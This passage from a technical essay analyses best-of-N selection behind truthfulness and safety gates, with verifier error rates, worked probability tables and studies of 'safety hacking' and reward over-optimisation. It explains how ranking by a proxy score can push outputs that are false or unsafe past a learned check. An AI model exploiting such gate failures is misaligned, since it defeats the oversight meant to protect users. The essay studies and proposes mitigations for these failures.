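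| Verifier | Uses search | FaStFact-Bench | VeriFastScore test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 42.1% | 68.8% |
| SAFE | Yes | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| FActScore | Yes | 47.4% | 56.6% |
| VeriFastScore | Yes | 36.3% | 38.3% |
| EAVer, trained from Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.9% | 41.6% |

Even the best verifiers accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. These figures cover only the extracted claims that matched an annotated one, and an unsupported claim is not always false. Still, the figures suggest that 10% would be an optimistic estimate of the false-acceptance rate for a general-purpose truthfulness filter.

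If an answer passes the filter only when the verifier accepts every claim in it, a few false claims are much harder to get through than one. With a verifier that accepts 36% of false claims and makes independent errors, at most 36% of answers with one false claim pass, but only about 5% of answers with three. Most of the falsehoods that reach the user would then be in answers that are otherwise accurate.

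Some of these errors come from the search and others from the judgment. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested one model with 9 billion parameters on 293 claims. They first gave it small collections of relevant evidence, so that almost any search would succeed. Among the claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted, the system labelled 34 "not enough information", although it had retrieved the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model itself chose that label, and in the other 18 an automatic consistency check overruled the model's verdict. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted it but entered "supported" as its verdict. The consistency check detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information",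 which was also wrong.

When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with the full ones, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. More elaborate search procedures did not recover the loss. In the error classification in *R2VC* (2026), the most common retrieval failure is finding pages about a different person or thing with a similar name.

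Checking is easier when the answer already cites a page. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a verifier for citations in long documents, which receives the claim and the cited page. It detected 97.3–98.6% of the errors that two human annotators had confirmed, and missed only errors in claims that the page partly supported. But it tests only whether the page supports the claim, so a false claim can pass if the page is wrong.

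### The share of accepted answers that are false

A user sees only accepted answers, so what matters to the user is how many of those are false. Let p be the share of drafts that are true, τ the share of true drafts that the gate accepts, and f the share of false drafts that it accepts. The false share of the accepted set is

(1 − p) × f / (p × τ + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose that 70 of 100 drafts are true, and the filter accepts 95% of true drafts and 10% of false ones. On average, it accepts 66.5 true drafts and 3 false ones, so about 4.3% of the accepted drafts are false. This share depends heavily on the generator and the question, as the next table shows. The last column uses a false-acceptance rate close to the best in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

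| True drafts | False share if f = 10% | False share if f = 36% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 4.3% | 14.0% |
| 10% | 48.6% | 77.3% |
| 2% | 83.8% | 94.9% |

When the generator nearly always repeats a misconception on a question, most of the answers that pass the filter are false, even though the filter rejects 90% of false drafts. A developer who measures only the average share of false answers across all questions could miss this.

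### Adding a second gate

In the example with 70 true drafts, adding a second gate with the same error rates would cut the false share from 4.3% to about 0.5% if its errors are independent of the first gate's. It would accept 95% of the 66.5 true drafts that passed the first gate, or about 63.2, and 10% of the 3 false ones, or 0.3. If the second gate makes exactly the same errors as the first, it rejects nothing new and the false share stays at 4.3%.

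Real verifiers fall somewhere in between. If the second gate accepts 60% of the false drafts that passed the first and 95% of the true ones, the false share is 2.8%. The second gate's benefit depends on how it performs on drafts that have already passed the first, which its overall accuracy doesn't measure.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that language models judging answers to mathematics problems often accept the same wrong answers. On average, a judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers. If eight judges erred independently at that rate, about 15% of wrong answers would get past at least six of them. In fact, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers did.

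This also limits what a majority vote can do. Let T₁ and F₁ be the probabilities that one judge accepts a correct and a wrong answer, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the probabilities that a majority of k judgments does. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁.

On those mathematics problems, going from one judgment to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. Voting lowered the correct share on 61% of problems, although the average stayed at about 72%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, raised that of correct ones by 7%, and increased the correct share on 86% of questions. A developer therefore can't assume that more votes will help, and has to measure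 how the verifiers' errors overlap on the questions at hand. Two models that search the same web pages seem likely to share errors when used as a truthfulness gate, because both would accept a misconception that those pages repeat.

### Drawing drafts until one passes

When a gate rejects every draft, the obvious remedy is to generate more. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan tested this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), using computer programs and a gate for correctness rather than truthfulness. Their two benchmarks consisted of short programming tasks, each with an original set of tests and a much larger extended set. The original tests acted as the gate, and the extended tests decided whether a program was correct. On the first benchmark, HumanEval, they generated at least 200 programs per task from each model.

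If a system keeps drawing until a program passes, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. More draws raise the chance that something passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. So if a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model cannot match it by drawing more. Stroebl and colleagues found this to be true of many weaker models compared with GPT-4o. In one typical false acceptance, a program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, and the original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

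Iyengar gives the exact probability that a system returns a correct answer when it draws N drafts and picks one of the accepted drafts at random:

P(correct) = (p × τ / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where s = p × τ + (1 − p) × f is the chance that a draft passes. The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that at least one draft passes. Sending the first draft to pass gives the same result as picking at random, while ranking the accepted drafts by engagement can do better or worse.

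Stroebl and colleagues then counted the harm of wrong programs. A correct program earned 1 point, no program earned 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, depending on the setting. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even though the calculation treated computing as free. With a large enough loss, the best number was zero. The best number also varied between models, and for the Code Llama and Command families it was much higher when wrong programs lost few points.

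The best number of attempts is low because tasks differ in difficulty. A system solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so further attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. To see the effect with a truthfulness gate, suppose that nine questions in ten are easy, that 95% of drafts are true on easy questions and 2% on hard ones, and that the gate again accepts 95% of true drafts and 10% of false ones. The system sends the first draft that passes, gaining 1 point if it is true and losing 4 if it is false.

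| Maximum drafts | Easy: true answer | Easy: false answer | Hard: true answer | Hard: false answer | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 9.8% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 18.5% | 0.80 |
| 8 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 10.2% | 52.8% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 16.2% | 83.8% | 0.56 |

Generating two drafts per question works best. More drafts barely improve results on easy questions, and on hard ones they add about five false answers for every true one. A chain that ranks by engagement needs several accepted drafts to choose from, so its developer has a reason to generate more than two.

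In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether late successes are less reliable. They grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier had accepted at least one solution and rejected at least one. Human experts then re-marked a sample of the accepted solutions and judged 28% wrong when two attempts had been enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. When a language model re-marked the solutions, the trend was the same but the shares were only 12%, 18% and 24%, so a developer who relied on it would have underestimated the problem by about half.

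The number of rejections is therefore useful evidence. In the invented example, if only one of eight drafts passes, the question is almost certainly hard, and the surviving draft has an 84% chance of being false. A system could decline to answer when so few drafts pass. That would work less well if the gate shares the generator's misconception, because most of the false drafts would pass too.

Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of passing programs that are wrong is higher for weaker models. Iyengar, using their data, measured the share of wrong programs that pass and found that it rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar describes this as a replication, although the measures differ. Both findings can be true because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, even if those mistakes are harder to detect. For example, if a strong model is right 90%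 of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is about 12%.

Reward models with a fixed threshold show a similar pattern. For 16 of 19, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed more often than those from a smaller one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A developer who upgrades the generator should therefore measure again how often the filter passes wrong answers.

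### The falsehoods a verifier was tested on

The rate f depends on the falsehoods being checked as well as the verifier, because some falsehoods are easier to spot than others. Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, showed how much this can matter with models that check statements about videos. For each of 400 videos, they paired a true statement with each of two kinds of false statement. For example, if a phone first appears in a video while some jars are partly hidden, the phone never appears according to one false statement. According to the other, it appears while the jars are fully visible. The verifier had to pick the true statement from each pair, so guessing would score 50%.

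Of the four models tested, InternVL did best against denials, scoring 86.5% when it answered without writing out its reasoning. But it scored 74.6% with the video removed, so most of its success didn't depend on the video. A developer who chose a verifier by its accuracy against denials would pick InternVL, which would score 54.1% against wrong details. Choosing by accuracy against wrong details would usually mean picking Qwen instead, and would raise that score to 63.0%.

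Most of a real generator's errors were wrong details. Of 100 wrong answers that Weng and Huang labelled by hand, 73 got a detail wrong and 3 denied the event. The choice of verifier also affected selection. A generator's first answer was correct 44% of the time. When the verifiers ranked five answers per video, Qwen raised accuracy to about 53% and InternVL to about 48%, roughly half the gain.

These verifiers ranked answers about videos, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a truthfulness gate for conversation. The lesson probably carries over, since Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% of the false claims in one of Zheng and colleagues' test sets and 69% in the other. A gate tested on famous myths might reject the ten-per-cent claim every time, yet accept an answer that gives the wrong date for the myth's origin. To estimate f for a particular system, a developer needs to label false drafts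 from its own generator, on the kinds of questions its users ask.

### True answers that the gate rejects

A stricter gate also rejects more true answers. Iyengar gives an example from software engineering, where a language model judged whether a proposed code change fixed a reported problem. With one attempt per problem and no gate, the system solved 32.5% of problems. When it discarded changes that scored below 0.5, it solved 25.1%, because the gate rejected correct changes and there were no other attempts to replace them. With more attempts, a strict gate became worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues likewise consider false rejections less serious than false acceptances, since a system can generate another answer.

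False rejections also fall more often on true answers that make more claims. Suppose a gate requires every claim to pass, and the verifier wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, independently. A true answer with 3 claims passes 91% of the time, while one with 20 claims passes 54% of the time. Short answers therefore make up a larger share of the accepted set than of the drafts, even though the longer ones were just as true. Vague answers have a similar advantage. "The brain is complex, and scientists are still learning how it works" contains nothing a search could refute, but it doesn't say how much of the brain people use.

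*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites earlier findings that metrics based only on precision favour short, less detailed answers. It also cites a study of AI search engines in which more precise citations were associated with more copying from sources and lower perceived usefulness.

Training shows more clearly that a truthfulness filter favors answers that say less. When *From Refuse to Richness* rewarded Qwen3-4B only for answers with no unsupported sentence, the share of such answers rose from 21% to 41%, but the average number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7, and a score for covering the important points fell from 0.46 to 0.33. A filter on a fixed generator can't change answers this much, because it can only choose among the drafts it receives. Training for truthfulness doesn't always shorten answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model trained only for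 precision improved on it by 24.7 percentage points and made more supported claims, but its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, apparently because some of the added facts were less relevant.

A second measure, recall, can show how much an answer leaves out. *FactCorrector* defines it as the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1, and combines it with precision in a harmonic mean. With K = 10, an answer with three claims, all true, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3, so its combined score is 0.46. An answer with 12 claims, 11 of them true, scores 0.96. The combined score favours the fuller answer even though one of its claims is false. A developer who wants to exclude falsehoods would therefore need to keep the truth gate and set a separate minimum for recall.

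Counting claims also rewards padding, since ten trivial facts satisfy K = 10 as well as ten important ones. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead compares the answer with a list of facts relevant to the question and gives the important ones more weight. For the question about the brain, such a list would include the fact that people use virtually all of it, and the vague answer would fail because it leaves that out.

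## How picking the top score concentrates the filter's errors

In the earlier example, 4.3% of the drafts that passed the truthfulness filter were false. If the system sent users a random accepted draft, they would see falsehoods at that rate. But a chain sends the accepted draft with the highest engagement score, which may be false far more or far less often.

The argument that they will be false more often goes like this:

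1. The gate accepts some false drafts.
2. Accepted false drafts reach very high engagement scores more often than accepted true ones do.
3. The system generates enough drafts to find those scores.
4. So the draft it sends is false more often than a random accepted draft.

Even the best fact-checking verifiers described earlier accepted more than a third of unsupported claims, so it is hard to dispute that truthfulness filters accept some falsehoods. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on how true and false drafts score on engagement and how many drafts the system generates.

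### A worked example

In the example, each draft has a 66.5% chance of being true and accepted, and a 3% chance of being false and accepted. Suppose 1% of the accepted true drafts and 20% of the accepted false ones have an engagement score above 0.95. Each draft then has a 0.665% chance of being true, accepted and above 0.95, and a 0.6% chance of being false, accepted and above 0.95, so about 47% of the accepted drafts above 0.95 are false.

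A single draft rarely scores that high, but with 300 drafts, at least one accepted draft does so about 98% of the time.

| Drafts | Chance that an accepted draft scores above 0.95 | Chance that the draft sent is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 8 | 9.7% | 7.8% |
| 30 | 31.7% | 17.5% |
| 100 | 72.0% | 35.1% |
| 300 | 97.8% | 46.5% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 47.4% |

Even with only eight drafts, the system sends falsehoods almost twice as often as with one. Ranking alone causes this increase, because every draft in the example has the same chance of being true. On real questions, a second effect adds to it. Rao and colleagues found that in mathematics, accepted solutions are wrong more often when it takes many attempts to get one.

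The last column assumes that above 0.95, true and false drafts have the same distribution of scores, and that the same holds below 0.95. If instead every true draft above 0.95 outscored every false one, the system would send a falsehood only about 11% of the time with 300 drafts, and almost never with 1,000. If every false draft above 0.95 outscored every true one, it would send a falsehood 84% of the time with 300 drafts, and nearly always with 1,000. A developer who knows only how many true and false drafts score above 0.95 therefore can't tell how often a larger search would send a falsehood.

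Ranking can also correct the gate's mistakes. Suppose instead that 20% of accepted true drafts and 1% of accepted false ones score above 0.95. Then only about 0.2% of the accepted drafts above 0.95 are false. With eight drafts, at least one accepted draft scores that high 68% of the time, so picking the highest engagement score removes most of the falsehoods that the gate missed.

### Why average scores can mislead

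Comparing the average engagement scores of true and false drafts can mislead a developer who is checking for this problem. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) analyses best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. If both groups have normally distributed scores, wrong answers can win even with a lower average, as long as their scores vary enough.

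Suppose the engagement scores of accepted true drafts average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Those of accepted false drafts average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, perhaps because some myths make good stories and others make no sense. The proportions of true and false drafts are the same as before.

| Engagement score above | Share of true drafts | Share of false drafts | False share of drafts above | Drafts needed, on average, to find one |
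|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 31% | 2.7% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 16% | 16% | 4.3% | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% | 58 |
| 0.8 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 43% | 630 |
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 0.62% | 90% | 4,800 |

Choosing from a few drafts makes the output more truthful, but choosing from many makes it much less truthful. A developer who tested this chain with three drafts per question would see accuracy improve and might reasonably conclude that more drafts would improve it further.

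### Which answers reach the highest scores in practice

Iyengar gives a formula for the accuracy of top-score selection when the number of drafts is large. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct, and let c(y) and w(y) be the probability densities of score y among correct and wrong drafts. Among drafts with score y, the share that are correct is

p × c(y) / (p × c(y) + (1 − p) × w(y)).

As the number of drafts grows, the probability that the chosen draft is accurate approaches the share of accurate drafts among the highest-scoring accepted ones. That share can be higher or lower than the average across all accepted drafts.

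The effect of picking the top score varies even for scores designed to measure correctness. Iyengar compared picking at random among the answers that language-model judges accepted with picking the answer scored highest by Weaver, which combines several weak verifiers. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, Weaver's top answer was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the random pick. On the science questions of GPQA, Weaver's top answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for the random pick when each answer was judged once.

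The effect of selecting by the same score can also depend on the generator. *Whether or Where?* (2026) measured how well reward models select computer programs. With the Eurus reward model, generating up to 32 programs per task lowered accuracy from its peak by 1.1 percentage points when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, and by 17.8 points when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them. The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished rather than malformed, as one would expect if reward models detect careless work more easily than subtle mistakes.

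Factual errors show a similar pattern. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, includes some inaccurate answers that language models wrote without being told to make mistakes, and others that they wrote when told to include subtle errors. Reward models had the most difficulty when all the inaccurate answers were of the first kind. A chain's generator also makes mistakes without being told to, so a general reward model used as the secondary score probably gives less protection than its performance on planted errors suggests.

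In other cases, the secondary score may favour correct outputs. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that wrong programs that pass their tests may follow coding conventions less well than correct ones. If so, a chain that filtered programs by tests and then ranked them by style would tend to rank those wrong programs lower. None of these experiments used an engagement score, so they don't show whether falsehoods are more engaging.

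### Safety hacking

Wachi and colleagues studied this problem in constrained best-of-N with a safety gate. They use the term "safety hacking" for cases where the output passes the learned safety check but is unsafe. Cases where the gate rejects every output and the system returns nothing do not count.

Whether safety hacking occurs depends on how often each kind of accepted output gets a high reward. For any score t, let S(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the gate and scores above t. Let U(t) be the corresponding probability for an unsafe output. Both quantities combine how common that kind of output is with how well it scores. For N independent draws, Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking is at least

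(1 − S(t))^N − (1 − S(t) − U(t))^N

and at most

1 − (1 − U(s))^N + (1 − S(s) − U(s))^N,

for any choice of t and s. The lower bound is the probability that at least one accepted unsafe output scores above t and no accepted safe output does. In that case, the system must return an unsafe output. For the upper bound, the system can't return an unsafe output if an accepted safe one scores above s and no accepted unsafe one does, so the bound is one minus the probability of that.

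The mathematics is the same if truth replaces safety. In the worked example, the probability that a draft is accepted and scores above 0.95 is 0.00665 for true drafts and 0.006 for false ones, counted as shares of all drafts. With 300 drafts and both t and s set to 0.95, the probability that the selected draft is false lies between about 11% and 86%. The gap is wide because a single cut-off doesn't rank the drafts above it. Other values of t and s can narrow it.

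If no safe output can score above t, and each draw has a 1% chance of producing an unsafe output that passes the filter and scores above t, the probability of safety hacking is at least 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500.

As N grows, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 if there is a cut-off t_N, which can change with N, such that

N × S(t_N) → 0 and N × U(t_N) → ∞.

The expected number of accepted safe outputs above the cut-off is N × S(t_N), and the expected number of accepted unsafe ones is N × U(t_N). The condition therefore requires the first number to shrink toward zero while the second keeps growing. If the second shrinks toward zero while the first keeps growing, the probability of picking an unsafe output approaches zero.

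Normally distributed errors can satisfy the condition. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ × √(2 × ln N) above the average. If the reward model's errors vary more for unsafe outputs than for safe ones, the best unsafe score exceeds the best safe score once N is large enough, no matter how large a fixed advantage the safe outputs have. Wachi and colleagues prove this for accepted outputs whose true rewards lie within a limited range.

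Best-of-N can often return an unsafe output even when the gate and the reward model have tiny average errors. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with only two possible outputs, both of which pass the gate. The generator produces the unsafe one with probability ε, and the reward model scores it slightly too high. Best-of-N then returns it whenever it appears among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 0.001, both models would look almost perfect in an evaluation of average error, yet with 3,000 draws the system returns the unsafe output 95% of the time.

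### A simulated chain

Wachi and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in a simulation. Each output had a 39% chance of being safe and accepted, a 1% chance of being unsafe but accepted, and a 60% chance of being rejected. The true reward was 0.8 for safe accepted outputs and 0.2 for unsafe ones. The chain ranked outputs by an estimate of this reward, and the estimate's error had a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe accepted outputs and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

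With one draw, 2.3% of returned outputs were unsafe. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward had fallen from about 0.786 to 0.200. On average, about 3,200 safe outputs and 82 unsafe ones in a batch of 8,192 pass the filter. The highest estimated reward is typically about 1.5 among these safe outputs and 2.6 among the unsafe ones, so an unsafe output is nearly always returned, even though safe ones outnumber them 39 to 1.

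Wachi and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. Choosing at random among the accepted outputs kept the unsafe proportion close to its starting level, so generating more outputs did not cause the problem by itself. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for both kinds of output, the unsafe proportion fell to zero by 32 draws, because the safe outputs' higher true reward then determined which output was picked. When the standard deviation was 0.6 for the unsafe outputs, the proportion was 0.697 at 8,192 draws. Removing the unsafe outputs from the accepted set kept the proportion at zero for any number of draws.

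The simulation confirms that the argument is valid, but its numbers come from the chosen standard deviations. It can't show how often real reward models give unsafe outputs such an advantage.

### Contamination and amplification in language models

Wachi and colleagues tested the chain on 714 adversarial prompts, drawing 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The gate was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, with a threshold of 0.95. The secondary score came from Beaver, a reward model developed for the Safe RLHF method described earlier. A separate classifier decided which responses were actually unsafe. The experiment filtered for safety, not truth, and neither of the reward models it compared was an engagement model.

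With the Beaver reward model, 9.1% of the returned responses were unsafe when the system drew one response per prompt, and 13.4% were unsafe when it drew 256. When Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with Skywork-Reward-V2 and kept everything else the same, the unsafe share fell from 9.1% to 6.8% over the same increase in draws.

False answers come from two sources, contamination and amplification. Contamination means that the filter has accepted some false outputs. Amplification is the added probability of choosing one of those outputs because of ranking. In the worked example, contamination alone would make 4.3% of the answers false, and with 300 drafts amplification adds another 42 percentage points.

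To measure amplification, they divided the unsafe results into two cases. In one, every accepted response was unsafe, so ranking made no difference to safety. In the other, the gate accepted both safe and unsafe responses, and an unsafe one had the highest reward. The table shows the rates as a percentage of prompts with at least one accepted response. It also includes a test with ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, as the gate instead of Llama Guard.

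| Gate and reward model | Unsafe with 1 draw | Unsafe with 256 draws | Only unsafe responses accepted (256 draws) | Unsafe response outscored safe ones (256 draws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With one draw there is nothing to rank, so all the unsafe results come from contamination. With 256 draws, at least one safe response has nearly always passed the gate, and most unsafe results occur because the reward model scored an unsafe response highest. Beaver and Skywork ranked the same accepted responses, so the difference between 13.4% and 6.8% comes entirely from the ranking. Unsafe accepted responses reached high Beaver scores more often than safe ones did, and the reverse was true for Skywork.

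This is good evidence that the choice of secondary score can determine whether more search helps or harms, but weaker evidence about how large the harm usually is. The increase with ShieldGemma was only 2.7 percentage points, and the two rates had standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. The measured rates also depend on the separate classifier, which Wachi and colleagues don't treat as ground truth. If this classifier often misjudges the kind of responses that Beaver scores highest, the true increase could be larger or smaller.

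Even with Beaver, the unsafe share stayed far below that in the simulation, where an unsafe pick was nearly certain. This is partly because the theorem applies to each prompt separately. If unsafe responses have the necessary advantage on 15% of prompts, the overall rate must eventually reach at least 15%, but it need not go much higher. Also, 256 draws may be too few to show what happens at the highest scores, so the drop in the unsafe share with Skywork doesn't guarantee that a larger search would remain safe.

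Beaver's own score did not reveal the problem. As the number of draws rose, the chosen responses received higher rewards from Beaver but lower ratings from GPT-5 mini, which Wachi and colleagues asked to rate responses for being both safe and useful.

### Coverage control

Wachi and colleagues also propose a way to limit amplification, which they call coverage control. The idea is to keep the system's choice fairly close to a random choice from the accepted set. Let π₀(y) be the probability of sending output y if the system picks an accepted output at random, and π(y) the probability under the rule it actually uses. The coverage coefficient C is the sum, over all accepted outputs, of

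π(y)² / π₀(y).

C is 1 if the system chooses at random, and it increases as the system concentrates on fewer outputs. If κ is the unsafe share of the accepted set, the probability of sending an unsafe output differs from κ by at most

√((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)).

In the proof, the difference is the covariance between how much the rule favours an output and whether that output is unsafe. It therefore can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, which are √(C − 1) and √(κ × (1 − κ)).

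In the worked example, κ is 4.3%. With C = 1.1, the system sends a falsehood at most 10.7% of the time, and with C = 2, at most 25%. Simply picking the top-scoring draft gives no useful limit, because C is then about half the number of accepted drafts. With 300 drafts, about 208 pass the gate, so C is about 104 and the bound is above 100%.

Constrained pessimistic sampling is a selection rule that keeps C small:

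1. Draw N outputs and discard those that the gate rejects.
2. Limit each remaining reward to a fixed range, so that one extreme score can't dominate.
3. Give each output the weight max(0, (r − λ) / β), where r is its limited reward and λ is set so that the average weight is 1.
4. Choose one output at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

The developer chooses β, which controls how strongly the rule favours high rewards. C can't exceed 1 plus the width of the range divided by β. In the earlier table, a gate at 0.8 accepts answers A, B and C, which have engagement scores of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.90. If β is 1, the rule sends answer A 26% of the time, answer B 31% and answer C 43%. If β is 0.1, it always sends answer C, just as plain selection would.

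The resulting limit on unsafe outputs doesn't depend on N, so a developer can generate more outputs without the risk rising towards certainty. In the simulation with 8,192 draws, the unsafe share was 1.5% with β = 1, 4.2% with β = 0.1, and 15.2% with β = 0.02. A larger β also lowers the reward, since the system often sends an output that isn't the highest-scoring one.

Coverage control can't remove the unsafe outputs that the gate accepted, and it doesn't guarantee a better result than plain selection. In the language-model test with Skywork and 256 draws, constrained pessimistic sampling returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. Skywork gave its highest scores to safe responses more often than Beaver did, so strong selection reduced the harm from contamination, and limiting selection lost part of that benefit. The bound limits how far the unsafe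 share can fall below κ as well as how far it can rise above it.

The guarantee also assumes the system draws all its outputs independently and filters them once. Some systems revise an output after seeing its score, or use scores to decide which partial answers to continue. Wachi and colleagues think such systems could amplify the gate's errors more, but they did not test this.

### Over-optimising a single score

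Researchers had already studied a related problem in systems without a filter. A reward model only approximates what people want, and choosing outputs with ever higher scores can eventually lead to worse outputs. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used those proxies to select outputs by best-of-N, and scored the selected outputs with the large model. As N increased, the large model's score first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

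score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1) / N).

Here d measures how far the selected outputs differ from the generator's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. This β is unrelated to the one in constrained pessimistic sampling. The score peaks at d = α / (2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for N up to 1,000, then tested it with N up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more comparisons also held up better.

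In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For M comparisons and K = d², they found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds log M, more search doesn't help unless the proxy has more data, and it may do harm.

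Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true reward to strong selection finding outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true when answers become very long. Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score still raises the true reward, but by less than the proxy score rises. If the noise and the true reward have equal variances, outputs with a proxy score 2 points above average have a true reward 1 point above average, on average.

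*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a more general version of the reassuring result. If the error is independent of the true reward, large errors are rare enough, and the true reward has no upper bound, then selecting for ever higher proxy scores raises the expected true reward without limit. Large errors are rare enough when errors are normally distributed, as they were in the simulated chain. That chain failed because its errors were larger for unsafe outputs than for safe ones, and so were not independent of what the chain was supposed to achieve.

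Over-optimisation of a single proxy would disappear if the proxy were perfect, but a chain with a perfect engagement score will still send a false answer whenever the most engaging draft that passes the truthfulness gate is false. If the gate were perfect, a flawed engagement score could lead the system to send a dull answer, but never a false one. Making the engagement score more accurate is therefore no substitute for improving the gate, and could make the chain less truthful by helping it pick engaging falsehoods more reliably.

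## What optimising for engagement does to accuracy

How often false outputs get the highest engagement scores depends on what people respond to and on what a generator writes when it is optimised to please them. Several experiments have optimised for replies, likes or persuasion, and some also checked the accuracy of the outputs. None applied a truthfulness filter before ranking, so they can show whether optimising for engagement favours false outputs, but not how much a filter would reduce that effect.

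### Best-of-four on a live chat app

In 2023 Chai Research tested best-of-N with an engagement score on its own users, who chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). The company generated replies with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which it fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made the model bland. The model normally drafted four replies to each message, and a smaller reward model picked one.

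The training labels came from users' behaviour rather than manual annotation. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and a third whether both would happen. Irvine and colleagues gave the chatbot with each reward model to a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model. Their retention tests used groups of at least 10,000 users.

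| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The score that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between the first row and the other two is probably real, but the difference between the second and third may not be.

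Irvine and colleagues report in their abstract that conversation length increased by up to 70%, but the largest increase in the paper's text and tables is 54%, and about 17 points of that came from switching to a better generator. The paper also has a few unfilled placeholders, including an improvement given as "X%", so its finer comparisons call for some caution.

Drawing more candidates lengthened conversations further. They were about 7% longer with eight drafts than with four, and about 14% longer with sixteen. Chai kept to four because more drafts use more compute and take longer, and an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%. On a live service, then, users' impatience puts some limit on how strongly a chain can select for engagement.

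The system had no accuracy filter, and Irvine and colleagues did not measure accuracy. It isn't obvious what accuracy would mean in a conversation with an invented character. The experiment is good evidence that choosing among only four drafts can change what users do for a month, but it doesn't show whether the chosen drafts were less true.

### What different kinds of response reward

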